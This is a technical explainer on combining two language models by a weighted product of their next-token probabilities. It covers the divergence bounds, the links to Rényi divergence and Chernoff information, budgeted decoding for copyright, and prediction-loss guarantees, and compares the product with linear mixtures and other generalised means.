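# Weighted products of language models: what the combination inherits from its members

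## What a weighted product of language models is

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. A weighted product is one way to combine two models' predictions for the same text. It raises each model's probabilities to a chosen power, multiplies the results for each possible next piece, and rescales the products so that they sum to one. Depending on the field, it is also called a log-linear combination, a logarithmic opinion pool or a product of experts.

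Engineers first combined language models to predict text more accurately. With large models, they may also do so to reduce an unwanted tendency, such as reciting training text word for word or writing insults. A developer can combine a capable model that has the tendency with a second model, often a weaker one, that lacks it. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* that practitioners increasingly rely on pre-trained models whose parameters they cannot easily update. A product needs only the two models' output probabilities, so developers can still use it when they cannot retrain the models.

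### From scores to probabilities

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The next-token distribution is the set of probabilities a model assigns to all possible next tokens, given the text so far. In *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) define each of these as the probability that a text begins with the tokens so far plus the candidate token, divided by the probability that it begins with the tokens so far. Repeatedly drawing a next token and adding it to the text produces whole texts with the right probabilities, so a developer needs only the next-token distribution at each step to generate text.

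The neural network inside the model first computes one real number per token, positive or negative. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. With z(x) for the logit of token x, and the sum running over all tokens y:

p(x) = exp(z(x)) / Σ exp(z(y))

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant cancels in the division. A logit is therefore the logarithm of the token's probability, plus a constant that all tokens share. An exponential is never zero, so softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, though it can be tiny.

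### The formula

Let p be the next-token distribution of the main model, the capable one, and q that of the second model, which is there to restrain or correct it. The weight w is the exponent on the second model. The weighted product r is

r(x) = p(x)^(1−w) · q(x)^w / Z

where the normaliser Z is the sum of p(y)^(1−w) · q(y)^w over all tokens y. At w = 0 the result is the main model unchanged, and at w = 1 it is the second model. For weights strictly in between, Z equals one only if the two distributions are identical; otherwise it is smaller, and Hinton (1999), in *Products of Experts*, traces the benefit of combining models to exactly this shortfall.

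In practice nobody needs to compute powers. Taking logarithms gives

log r(x) = (1−w) · log p(x) + w · log q(x) − log Z

and since logits are log-probabilities up to a shared constant, the weighted sum of the two models' logits differs from log r(x) only by a shared constant, which softmax removes. Adding weighted logits and applying softmax is the same operation as multiplying weighted probabilities and rescaling.

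The formula multiplies the two models' probabilities for the same token, so both models need the same vocabulary. Models from different developers usually have different vocabularies. To combine such models, Chijiwa and colleagues convert each one to the largest vocabulary the models have in common, without changing each model's distribution over texts.

### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the third is unwanted. The main model gives (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and the second model gives (0.60, 0.399, 0.001). They differ little on the first two tokens and by a factor of 100 on the third. Set w = 0.5, so that each exponent is one half and the product is a square root:

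- first token: √(0.60 × 0.60) = 0.600
- second token: √(0.30 × 0.399) ≈ 0.346
- third token: √(0.10 × 0.001) = 0.010

These sum to Z ≈ 0.956, and dividing by Z gives r ≈ (0.628, 0.362, 0.010). The unwanted third token falls from 10% to about 1%. Both models give the first token exactly 60%, but it rises to about 63% because rescaling redistributes the probability that the third token lost.

Ratios of probabilities are often easier to follow than the probabilities themselves, because Z cancels. The odds of the first token against the third are 6 to 1 in the main model and 600 to 1 in the second. In the product they are 60 to 1, the geometric mean of the two.

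The obvious alternative is the linear mixture, the weighted average (1−w) · p(x) + w · q(x). At w = 0.5 it gives (0.60, 0.3495, 0.0505), which leaves the unwanted token at 5%. The gap persists at other weights:

| Weight w on the second model | Weighted product r | Unwanted token in r | Unwanted token in the linear mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.25 | (0.629, 0.338, 0.033) | 3.3% | 7.5% |
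| 0.5 | (0.628, 0.362, 0.010) | 1.0% | 5.1% |
| 0.75 | (0.616, 0.381, 0.003) | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1 | (0.600, 0.399, 0.001) | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The linear mixture needs a weight of about 0.9 on the second model to reduce the unwanted token's probability to 1%, which leaves a weight of only about 0.1 on the main model.

### "And" against "or"

Hinton describes a mixture as picking one of the models at random and then letting that model generate the output. This explains the remaining 5%. Half of the draws come from the main model, so the unwanted token keeps at least half of its old probability, however small its probability under the second model. A token is likely in the mixture if either model makes it likely. In a product, a low probability under either model lowers the result, so a token is likely only if both models give it a reasonable probability.

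Chan and colleagues show the difference on real text. They ran GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two sets of predictions. "James Baldwin" is a probable completion of the author prompt but an improbable one of the physicist prompt, and it was improbable in the product. Completions plausible under both prompts were more probable.

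If one member gives an outcome zero probability, so does the product, for any positive weight. *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling* (Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the known limitations of the method, since a single expert can make large portions of the outcomes impossible. Softmax does not produce exact zeros, so a language model that gives a token very low probability suppresses it in the product without ruling it out. Good tokens are suppressed this way just as effectively as bad ones.

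### KL divergence

Comparing r with p and q calls for a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The standard one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. From a to b it is

KL(a||b) = Σ a(x) · log(a(x) / b(x))

or in words, the average under a of log(a/b). It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. In the three-token example, with natural logarithms, KL(p||q) is about 0.375 and KL(q||p) is about 0.109. KL(p||q) is larger because of the third token, where the ratio p/q is 100. Averaging under p counts that token one time in ten, while averaging under q counts it one time in a thousand. A large KL(a||b) thus means that a often produces things that b makes rare, but KL(a||b) can be quite small when b often produces things that a makes rare.

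The product and the linear mixture minimise KL divergence in opposite directions. Chan and colleagues show that the product is the distribution r that minimises (1−w) · KL(r||p) + w · KL(r||q), the weighted sum of the divergences from r to the members. The linear mixture minimises the weighted sum of the divergences from the members to r. Both belong to the family of generalised means. The difference in direction explains why the product acts as an "and" and the mixture as an "or". KL(r||p) is large if r puts probability on tokens that p makes rare, so the best r avoids those tokens. In the other direction, the sum is large if r gives low probability to tokens that a member often produces, so the best r covers everything that either member produces.

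### When the weights do not sum to one

So far the exponents have been 1−w and w, which sum to one, but the formula doesn't require that. In *Normalized Log-Linear Interpolation of Backoff Language Models is Efficient*, Heafield, Geigle and colleagues let the weights be any real numbers, which can soften or sharpen a distribution. A negative weight divides by a model instead of multiplying by it.

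Suppose the exponents are a on p and b on q, both positive, with sum s. Then p^a · q^b is the ordinary product with exponents a/s and b/s, raised to the power s. The ratio of a to b sets the balance between the models, and s separately controls how sharp the distribution is. A sum above one makes likely tokens likelier, and a sum below one flattens the distribution. With a = b = 1, the example gives (0.7503, 0.2495, 0.0002), so the first token has a probability of 75%, although neither model gives it more than 60%. With a = b = 0.25, the example gives (0.530, 0.402, 0.068), and the unwanted token returns to nearly 7%. Here Z is about 1.46, so the rule that Z cannot exceed one also depends on the exponents summing to one.

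When the weights sum to more than one, the sharpening this causes can easily be mistaken for a benefit of combining the models. Hinton writes that products can be much sharper than the individual models, but in his basic formula every exponent is one, so with two models the sum s is already 2. When the weights sum to one, the product need not be sharper than every member. In the example, the product at w = 0.5 has lower entropy than the main model but slightly higher entropy than the second model.

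If the second model is uniform, it gives every token the same probability, so its factor q(x)^w is a constant and is absorbed into the normalizing constant Z. The product is then p(x)^(1−w), rescaled, which is equivalent to multiplying the main model's logits by 1−w. Developers make the same adjustment with temperature, a number T that divides the logits before the softmax. A T above one flattens the distribution, and a T below one sharpens it. A uniform second model with weight w therefore only sets the temperature to 1/(1−w).

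At w = 0.5 the temperature is 2, and the main model's probabilities change from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to (0.473, 0.334, 0.193). The probability of the unwanted token, the last of the three, almost doubles. A second model with no preference between tokens still does harm, because it raises the probability of tokens the main model made rare, including bad ones.

Gutkin (2000), in *Log-Linear Interpolation of Language Models*, reaches the same result by starting from a uniform model. He looks for the distribution with the smallest KL divergence to the uniform model, subject to fixed KL divergences to the models he wants to combine. The solution is a weighted product. The normaliser absorbs the uniform model's constant factor, and if the multipliers in the derivation are positive, the exponents on the remaining models sum to less than one, with the uniform model's weight making up the difference.

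### Where the idea comes from

The formula predates its use in language modelling. Statisticians had long studied how to merge several experts' probability judgements into one, and *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveyed their proposals. One of these, the logarithmic opinion pool, is the weighted product with non-negative weights that sum to one.

Carvalho and colleagues review the advantages of pooling experts' probabilities with a weighted product. Updating each expert on new evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. In language models, a filter that multiplies each token's probability by a fixed factor can therefore be applied either to both models before the product or to the product afterwards. The pool also preserves the ordering of odds between two outcomes. If every expert's odds are at least as high in one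 case as in another, so are the pool's. The linear mixture lacks this second property. Carvalho and colleagues credit Christian Genest and co-workers with proving that, given at least three outcomes and mild conditions, only the weighted product has it.

Dietrich Klakow brought the formula to language models in 1998 under the name log-linear interpolation, as both Gutkin and Heafield and colleagues record. Early experiments had it predicting text better than linear mixtures did, but few people adopted it, and Heafield and colleagues blame the normaliser. The language models of that period were tables of word sequences, which could return the probability of one word without touching the rest of the vocabulary. Computing Z meant a sum over the whole vocabulary for every query. Whittaker and Klakow (2002), in *Efficient construction of long-range language models using log-linear interpolation*,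 looked for faster ways to compute it, and Heafield and colleagues later showed how to do all the sums in advance. For neural models the obstacle has mostly gone. They compute a logit for every token anyway, so the sum costs next to nothing, and the real expense is running two networks. (It returns in full for a product over whole texts, which is a different distribution from a product rescaled at every token.)

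A year after Klakow's paper, Hinton used the same multiplication for another purpose in his products of experts. He trains the experts together so that each specialises in one constraint. For sentences, one expert could check that tenses agree and another that subject and verb agree in number. An expert can give nonsense a high probability as long as another gives it a low one, and joint training pushes the experts towards errors that do not overlap. Hinton contrasts this with the literature on opinion pools, where researchers mostly sought good weights for experts that had learned separately.

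The main model p and the second model q are usually trained before anyone multiplies them, and nothing in their training guarantees that q assigns low probability exactly where p goes wrong, or adequate probability where p is good. The three-token example was built to have both features. The formula gives the odds between any two tokens at a single step, but real skills and bad habits extend over hundreds of tokens, so a developer cannot tell from the formula alone which of them the product r inherits from p and q.

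## How far the product can lie from each of its members

KL divergence limits how far the product r can move from the main model p and from the second model q at a single prediction, although it does not distinguish skills from bad habits. The limits hold for any pair of models and all follow from one equation. Here w lies between 0 and 1 and logarithms are natural, so divergences are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

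### One identity

Let s be any distribution over the vocabulary. For every token x, the weighted sum of log p(x) and log q(x) equals log r(x) + log Z. Subtract both from log s(x). Because 1−w and w sum to one, log s(x) splits into the same two shares, and the result is

(1−w) · log(s(x)/p(x)) + w · log(s(x)/q(x)) = log(s(x)/r(x)) − log Z

Averaging over tokens drawn from s turns each log-ratio into a KL divergence:

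(1−w) · KL(s||p) + w · KL(s||q) = KL(s||r) − log Z

In *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) make this identity central to one of their proofs and credit Imre Csiszár with using it earlier.

The left side is the weighted sum of the divergences from s to the two members. On the right, log Z does not depend on s, and KL(s||r) is zero when s equals r and positive otherwise. So r is the only minimiser of the weighted sum, as Chan and colleagues also found, and the minimum is −log Z. The identity also shows that any other s raises the sum by exactly KL(s||r). In the three-token example at w = 0.5, the linear mixture has a KL divergence of 0.040 from the product, so its weighted sum is 0.085, compared with 0.045 for the product.

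Setting s = r leaves

(1−w) · KL(r||p) + w · KL(r||q) = −log Z

In the example, KL(r||p) is 0.0725 and KL(r||q) is 0.0175. Their mean is 0.0450, which matches −log Z with Z ≈ 0.956.

The normaliser Z therefore measures how much the two models disagree at each prediction, given the chosen weight. A developer who is already computing the product can get Z with almost no extra computation, but has to convert both sets of logits to log-probabilities before combining them. Each model's raw logits include an arbitrary additive constant, so the denominator of a softmax over their sum is not Z.

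### The bounds

Neither term on the left of the last equation can be negative, so neither can exceed the total. For weights strictly between 0 and 1,

KL(r||p) ≤ −log Z / (1−w)

KL(r||q) ≤ −log Z / w

In the example, both limits are 0.090, which is close to the true value for p (0.0725) but about five times the true value for q (0.0175).

These limits still contain Z, which depends on the weight. To get limits in terms of the two models alone, put s = p in the identity. KL(p||p) is zero, and what remains is

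KL(p||r) = w · KL(p||q) + log Z

For the example this gives 0.1875 − 0.0450 = 0.1425. The left side cannot be negative, so −log Z is at most w · KL(p||q). Substituting that into the limit on KL(r||p) gives

KL(r||p) ≤ (w / (1−w)) · KL(p||q)

Putting s = q instead shows that −log Z is also at most (1−w) · KL(q||p). The factor 1−w then cancels:

KL(r||p) ≤ KL(q||p)

So at any weight, the product is no further from the main model than the second model is. By the same argument with the roles swapped, KL(r||q) is at most KL(p||q).

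Which limit on KL(r||p) is tighter depends on the weight. In the example, KL(p||q) is 0.375 and KL(q||p) is 0.109. The limit with the factor w/(1−w) is tighter up to a weight of about 0.23. Above that, it soon becomes too loose to be useful. At w = 0.5 it is 0.375, five times the true value, while the other limit, KL(q||p), stays at 0.109.

This limit is a reason to choose a second model q that rarely produces anything p makes rare. Suppose q is a copy of p with the bad tokens deleted and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. Van Erven and Harremoës work out the divergence for this kind of pair, and KL(q||p) is −log of the probability that p gives to the remaining tokens. If p puts 10% on bad tokens, that is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. The product of p and q is then q itself at every positive weight, because q's zeros remove the bad tokens from the product and the two models agree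 on the odds among the others.

The q of the three-token example is nearly this ideal, which is why its KL(q||p), at 0.109, is so close to 0.105. A real second model is often smaller and worse at ordinary prediction. It regularly produces tokens that p rightly makes rare, which raises KL(q||p), so the theory allows the product to be much further from p.

### The normaliser as a Rényi divergence

The quantity −log Z has a name in information theory. For a positive order α other than one, the Rényi divergence of p from q is

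D_α(p||q) = (1 / (α−1)) · log Σ p(x)^α · q(x)^(1−α)

With α = 1−w, the sum is Z and the factor in front is −1/w, so

−log Z = w · D_(1−w)(p||q)

The order α of a Rényi divergence sets how much weight it places on the tokens where p most exceeds q. As α approaches one, Rényi divergence becomes KL divergence. As α grows without limit, it becomes the max-divergence, the largest value of log(p/q) over all tokens. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that Rényi divergence never decreases as α rises. Since 1−w is below one, D_(1−w)(p||q) is at most KL(p||q), which gives a second proof of the bound −log Z ≤ w · KL(p||q).

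It also explains why that limit can be so loose. KL(p||q) grows without bound as q's probability for a single token shrinks towards zero. Rényi divergence of an order below one stays bounded, provided that both models still give some probability to another token. Suppose the second model in the example gave the unwanted token a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, with the difference going to the second token. KL(p||q) would nearly triple, from 0.375 to 1.065, but −log Z at w = 0.5 would rise only from 0.045 to 0.055.

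A weighted geometric mean of two numbers is never below the smaller of them, so Z is at least the sum over all tokens of the smaller of p(x) and q(x). That sum is the overlap of the two distributions, so −log Z cannot exceed −log of the overlap. In the example the overlap is about 0.90 for either version of q, so −log Z stays below 0.11 at every weight. −log Z can be large only when p and q put most of their probability on different tokens, and an extreme ratio between their probabilities for a token that p produces one time in ten isn't enough.

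### The path from p to q

As w rises from 0 to 1, the product traces a path from p to q. Nielsen (2022), in *Revisiting Chernoff Information with Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families*, studies such paths for general probability distributions. He treats all the products of a given pair as a one-parameter exponential family, which means that a single number tilts a fixed distribution by a fixed score. With p as the starting point, the score is log(p(x)/q(x)):

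r(x) = p(x) · exp(−w · log(p(x)/q(x))) / Z

In such a family, the slope of −log Z with respect to w is the average of log(p/q) under r. At w = 0, where r is p, the slope is KL(p||q). It decreases as w grows, reaching −KL(q||p) at w = 1. So −log Z starts at zero, rises to a single peak and returns to zero.

The same average equals KL(r||q) − KL(r||p), since the log r terms cancel. r is nearer to p where −log Z increases with w, and nearer to q where it decreases. A plot of −log Z against w also shows both divergences. The tangent line at the chosen weight has height KL(r||p) at w = 0 and KL(r||q) at w = 1.

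In the three-token example the path runs as follows:

| Weight w | −log Z | KL(r\|\|p) | KL(r\|\|q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.008 | 0.216 |
| 0.25 | 0.047 | 0.033 | 0.090 |
| 0.344 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.073 | 0.018 |
| 0.75 | 0.026 | 0.096 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.109 | 0 |

As w increases from 0 to 1, KL(r||p) always rises and KL(r||q) always falls, but at different rates. Let V be the variance of log(p/q) under r. Differentiating the tangent formulas shows that KL(r||p) grows at the rate w · V and KL(r||q) shrinks at the rate (1−w) · V. Near w = 0, KL(r||q) therefore falls at a rate close to V, while KL(r||p) barely grows. A weight of 0.1 already removes 42% of the divergence from q and adds 0.008 nats of divergence from p. It also lowers the probability of the unwanted token from 10% to about 6.5%. Near w = 1, increasing the weight further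 barely reduces KL(r||q) but still increases KL(r||p).

This is an argument for small weights, but it only concerns how much one divergence rises as the other falls, not whether 6.5% is low enough.

The two divergences are equal at the peak of −log Z, which here occurs at a weight of about 0.344. The height of the peak, here 0.050, is the Chernoff information of p and q. Statisticians introduced it for a different problem, deciding from repeated draws whether p or q produced them. The larger the Chernoff information, the faster the probability of a wrong decision falls as the number of draws grows.

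Among all distributions s, the product at the peak minimises the larger of KL(s||p) and KL(s||q). If w* is the weight at the peak, the larger divergence is at least the average of the two with weights 1−w* and w*, and by the identity that average is at least −log Z for every s. The product attains this bound because both of its divergences equal −log Z. Nielsen accordingly describes the Chernoff information as the radius of the smallest KL ball that encloses both p and q.

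He also shows that the weight at the peak is unique whenever p and q differ, and finds it by repeated halving. He starts with the interval from 0 to 1, computes both divergences at the midpoint and keeps the half in which they must cross. Ten halvings determine the weight to within 0.001.

A developer who wants a compromise with no preference between p and q could use this weight. The case for it is weak when p is a capable model and q is its corrective, because divergence from p may mean lost ability, while divergence from q may mean that some of the unwanted tendency remains. There is no reason to treat a nat of one as equal in importance to a nat of the other.

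### A budget in place of a weight

It may be more natural to fix how far the output may stray from the second model and let the weight follow. Suppose the developer trusts q and sets a KL budget k. The task is then to find the distribution s that

minimises KL(s||p) subject to KL(s||q) ≤ k

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, pose this problem for a main model that may recite copyrighted text and a second model whose training text was all openly licensed. They introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, which acts as a price on divergence from q, and minimise

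KL(s||p) + λ · (KL(s||q) − k)

over distributions that sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each s(x) to zero gives

log(s(x)/p(x)) + 1 + λ · (log(s(x)/q(x)) + 1) + c = 0

where c is the multiplier for the requirement that probabilities sum to one. Collecting the terms in log s(x),

(1+λ) · log s(x) = log p(x) + λ · log q(x) + constant

and dividing by 1+λ and exponentiating,

s(x) ∝ p(x)^(1/(1+λ)) · q(x)^(λ/(1+λ))

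This is the weighted product with w = λ/(1+λ). Probabilities must also be non-negative, but He and colleagues show that the best s gives every token a positive probability, so this requirement doesn't change the solution.

The identity shows, without calculus, that no distribution within the budget is closer to the main model p than the product that uses up the budget exactly. Let r be that product, so that KL(r||q) = k, and let s be any other distribution with KL(s||q) ≤ k. The weighted sum of divergences is at least as large for s as for r. The q term is no larger for s, so the p term must be at least as large, which means KL(s||p) ≥ KL(r||p).

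Finding the weight is a one-dimensional search. KL(r||q) falls continuously from KL(p||q) at w = 0 to zero at w = 1, so any budget between those values matches exactly one weight. If the budget is at least KL(p||q), the main model already satisfies it. If the budget is zero, only q qualifies. For budgets in between, He and colleagues use Newton's method, which follows the local slope towards the solution. Their algorithm keeps an interval that contains the solution and halves it whenever a Newton step would land outside. It takes at most 20 Newton steps, all of which reuse probabilities the two networks have already computed.

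For the three-token example with a budget of k = 0.1, the search gives w ≈ 0.23, where the unwanted token has a probability of 3.6% and KL(r||p) is 0.030. The multiplier there is λ = w/(1−w) ≈ 0.30, so raising the budget by a small amount lowers KL(r||p) by about 0.30 times that amount. The multiplier grows as the budget tightens. At w = 0.75 it is 3, so a small further reduction in KL(r||q) raises KL(r||p) by about three times as much.

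A fixed budget and a fixed weight both produce weighted products, but they behave differently over a series of predictions. A fixed weight changes the main model's probabilities wherever the two models differ. Under a budget of 0.1, the output is exactly the main model's distribution p at every prediction where KL(p||q) is at most 0.1, and the second model's weight rises only where the disagreement is larger. If the second model is weaker but its errors are mild at most steps, the budget leaves the main model's probabilities unchanged at those steps. Dividing one budget among many tokens is a separate problem.

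A developer who mainly wants to preserve ability could instead limit KL(s||p) and get as close to q as that limit allows. The same argument with p and q exchanged shows that the solution is again a weighted product. In the example, limiting the divergence from p to 0.033 gives a weight of 0.25.

### What an average hides

All of these limits apply to averages over outcomes. In the example at w = 0.5, the product r gives the unwanted token more than ten times the probability that q gives it. But KL(r||q) is only 0.0175, because r produces that token about once in a hundred draws, so its large log-ratio adds little to the average. A product with a small KL divergence from a trusted model can therefore still make the outcome the developer fears many times more likely.

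*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses limits on divergence to bound the probability of copying. The bound on any given event follows immediately from a limit on max-divergence, but with a limit on KL divergence it also requires the assumption that the log-ratio stays close to its average in nearly all draws.

He and colleagues also solve the budget problem with max-divergence in place of KL divergence, and the answer is no longer a weighted product. It is

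s(x) = min(c · p(x), e^k · q(x))

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. No token may exceed e^k times its probability under q, and the main model's other probabilities are scaled up together to fill the gap. With a cap of ten times q, the three-token example becomes (0.66, 0.33, 0.01). The unwanted token ends up at 1%, about where the product at w = 0.5 puts it. The odds between the two harmless tokens remain 2 to 1, as in the main model, whereas the product shifts them to about 1.7 to 1. On this example clipping does the job with less interference.

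The weighted product is the best choice when the criterion is average divergence, but a developer who worries about rare disasters has reason to use a different criterion. He et al. still mostly use KL divergence because they consider a worst-case criterion too restrictive for copyright, where courts look for substantial similarity between works rather than ruling on a single improbable token.

The limits also become weak when p and q differ greatly. Suppose p puts 98% on one token and q puts 98% on another, each gives the other's top token 0.01%, and both give the remaining 1.99% to a third. At w = 0.5 the product is about (0.249, 0.249, 0.501), so about half of the probability falls on a token that is unlikely under both models. The identity still holds, and both divergences equal −log Z = 3.23. But the limit −log Z/(1−w) is 6.45, and the limits in terms of KL(p||q) and KL(q||p) are both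 9.01.

Numbers of that size rule out almost nothing, so the theory is informative mainly when the models mostly agree. Pinsker's inequality, which van Erven and Harremoës quote as a standard result, converts a KL divergence into a limit on the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. That sum can never exceed 2, so the inequality adds no restriction once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats. In the three-token example, by contrast, KL(r||p) = 0.0725, which limits the sum to less than 0.39. Its actual value is 0.18.

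Even a tight limit does not depend on what the tokens are. Suppose the third token in the example were the correct answer to a hard question, which the main model finds one time in ten and the second model almost never. The divergences in the table and the suppression would all stay the same. He and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own setting, where a large divergence between the models can come from memorised text or from useful, rare knowledge that the second model lacks. Separating the two cases requires a measure that depends on which token is correct.

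## Prediction loss: the guarantee for products and for averages

Log loss measures how well a language model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave that token 60% has a loss of 0.51 nats at that step, and one that gave it 0.1% has a loss of 6.9 nats. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text and often report the exponential of the average, called perplexity. Computing log loss requires knowing which token came next in the text, but not judging whether the output is good.

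Write t for the true distribution of the next token. The expected log loss of a model a is

L(a) = −Σ t(x) · log a(x)

This equals the entropy of t, which no model can get below, plus KL(t||a).

### The product against the average member

Taking negative logarithms of the product formula and averaging under t gives

L(r) = (1−w) · L(p) + w · L(q) + log Z

This is the KL identity with the true distribution in place of s. Because log Z is never positive, the product's loss is at most the weighted average of the members' losses. This bound also holds for each token, because the equation holds before averaging over tokens.

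Heskes (1998), in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools*, derived the decomposition for any number of experts and called −log Z the "ambiguity". The decomposition generalises an older result about squared error. If each expert predicts a number with Gaussian noise of the same size, the product averages their predictions, and the decomposition reduces to the known formula for the error of averaged neural networks.

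Because Z does not depend on the truth t, a developer can compute how far the product beats the average member without knowing any correct answers. Checking whether it beats the better member does require those answers.

The three-token example at w = 0.5 shows both outcomes. In the table, the first token's true frequency is fixed at 60%, the third token's varies, and the second token's is the remainder. Losses are in nats.

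| True frequency of the third token | Main model p | Second model q | Average of the two losses | Product r | Linear mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (p is exactly right) | 0.898 | 1.273 | 1.085 | 1.040 | 0.920 |
| 2% | 0.810 | 0.794 | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.766 |
| 0.1% (q is exactly right) | 0.789 | 0.680 | 0.735 | 0.690 | 0.729 |

The product's loss is 0.045 below the members' average loss in every row because Z is the same. Its loss is lower than both members' losses only in the middle row, where p gives the third token too much probability and q gives it too little.

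### When a second model helps

Subtracting L(p) from both sides of the decomposition gives

L(r) − L(p) = w · (L(q) − L(p)) + log Z

If q is the worse predictor, the product beats the main model only when −log Z exceeds w times the gap between their losses. Because log Z is a convex function of w, so is the product's loss, and its slope at w = 0 settles whether any weight can help. That slope is

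L(q) − L(p) − KL(p||q)

If it is zero or positive, every positive weight leaves the loss unchanged or raises it. The difference L(q) − L(p) is the average of log(p/q) under the truth, and KL(p||q) is the same average under p. A second model can therefore lower the loss only if p's average advantage over q is smaller under the truth than under p. When p is exactly right, the two averages are equal and adding any different model raises the loss, as in the first row of the table.

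For models that are close together, Heskes approximates the gain by a quadratic function of the weights. With two models it is

−log Z ≈ (w · (1−w) / 2) · J

where J is KL(p||q) + KL(q||p). Minimising the approximate loss gives a best weight of

w ≈ 1/2 − (L(q) − L(p)) / J

or zero if that number is negative. Two equally good models get equal weight, and the second model's weight shrinks as its loss grows relative to the disagreement. In the middle row of the table this gives about 0.53.

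Heskes proposed the approximation for ensembles of networks trained on resampled versions of one data set. Each network has partly fitted the noise in that data, so estimating its loss on the same data is biased, and he corrects for this before optimising. The solution usually gives many networks a weight of zero. Because the loss estimates are uncertain, he solves the problem for about 20 random variations of them and averages the weights, which avoids relying on them too heavily. The resulting weights are chosen for prediction, but a developer who adds q to suppress a bad habit may well want a larger weight.

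The decomposition also limits what that larger weight can cost. Dropping log Z leaves

L(r) − L(p) ≤ w · (L(q) − L(p))

If the second model is 0.3 nats per token worse on ordinary text, giving it a weight of 0.2 raises the average loss by at most 0.06 nats, or the perplexity by about 6%. A developer can measure the gap between the two models before combining them. But a worse second model raises this limit, and the gap on a single token can be very large.

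### The linear mixture's safety net

The linear mixture also does at least as well as the average member, as Heskes notes, because the logarithm is concave. It has a second guarantee as well. The mixture gives each token at least (1−w) · p(x), whatever q does, so

−log m(x) ≤ −log p(x) + log(1/(1−w))

where m is the mixture. By the same argument its loss is at most log(1/w) above that of q. With equal weights, the most that the mixture can lose to either member on any prediction is log 2, or 0.69 nats, which at worst doubles the perplexity. With a weight of 0.1 on the second model, the mixture can lose at most 0.105 nats to the main model.

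The product has no such limit. Suppose there are two possible tokens, the first is correct, the main model gives it 90%, and the second model gives it one in a million. At w = 0.5:

- The main model's loss is 0.11 and the second model's is 13.8.
- The linear mixture gives the correct token 45%, for a loss of 0.80.
- The product gives it 0.3%, for a loss of 5.8.

The decomposition still holds. The average of the two losses is 6.96, and the product's loss is 1.15 below it. But this is still much higher than the loss of the main model alone, which was almost certain of the right answer. Each time q's probability for the correct token falls by another factor of ten, the product's loss rises by about 1.15 nats, without limit, while the mixture's loss barely changes. A smaller weight helps a good deal. At w = 0.1, the product gives the correct token a probability of 64%, compared with 81% for the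 mixture.

The product does better than the mixture on tokens where the members roughly agree, because dividing by Z raises those tokens' probabilities. Which rule has the lower average loss therefore depends on how often the actual next token is one the members disagree about. In the three-token example, the mixture has the lower average loss when the third token occurs more than about 2.5% of the time.

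Language model builders long preferred mixtures. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013) reports that a linear mixture of all the models tried, with weights tuned on held-out text, had the best perplexity on its test data. This was about 35% lower than the baseline, a smoothed model based on five-word sequences. A weak model can still improve a combination if its errors differ enough from those of the other models. In this mixture, one model with poor perplexity received a relatively high weight, while the baseline received a small one.

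### Minimum, product, average, maximum

The product and the linear mixture belong to a family of rules with one adjustable number, the order τ. For two models the rule is

s(x) = ((1−w) · p(x)^τ + w · q(x)^τ)^(1/τ) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. At τ = 1 this is the linear mixture, and as τ approaches 0 it becomes the weighted product. As τ falls without limit, the rule takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each token and rescales. As τ rises without limit, it takes the larger.

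Chan and colleagues prove that each member of the family is the best compromise under its own measure of distance. For any τ other than 0 and 1, it is the only distribution that minimises the weighted sum of its divergences to the members, with the divergence from s to a given by

D(s||a) = (1 − Σ s(x)^(1−τ) · a(x)^τ) / (τ · (1−τ))

The proof uses a Lagrange multiplier, as in the budget problem. At the minimum, s(x)^(−τ) times the weighted sum of the members' τ-th powers is the same for every token, which gives the formula above. The divergence becomes KL divergence in one direction at τ = 0 and in the other direction at τ = 1.

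The last column of this table applies each rule, with equal weights, to the three-token example. Here a stands for each member in turn.

| Order τ | Rule | What the rule minimises | Unwanted token |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | The larger of the max-divergences from s to the members | 0.1% |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | Average of Σ (s−a)²/a | 0.2% |
| 0 | Product | Average of KL(s\|\|a) | 1.0% |
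| 1 | Linear mixture | Average of KL(a\|\|s) | 5.1% |
| 2 | Quadratic mean | Average of Σ (a−s)²/s | 6.9% |
| +∞ | Maximum | The larger of the max-divergences from the members to s | 9.1% |

At orders of zero or below, a token gets zero probability if any member gives it zero. Chan and colleagues call these rules consensus-seeking. They call rules of order above zero coverage-seeking, since a token keeps some probability as long as one member gives it some.

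Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* that, for equal weights and members with no zero probabilities, every order from 0 to 1 does at least as well as the average member on every outcome. A developer could suppress the unwanted token further by going below the product (order 0), but would lose this guarantee.

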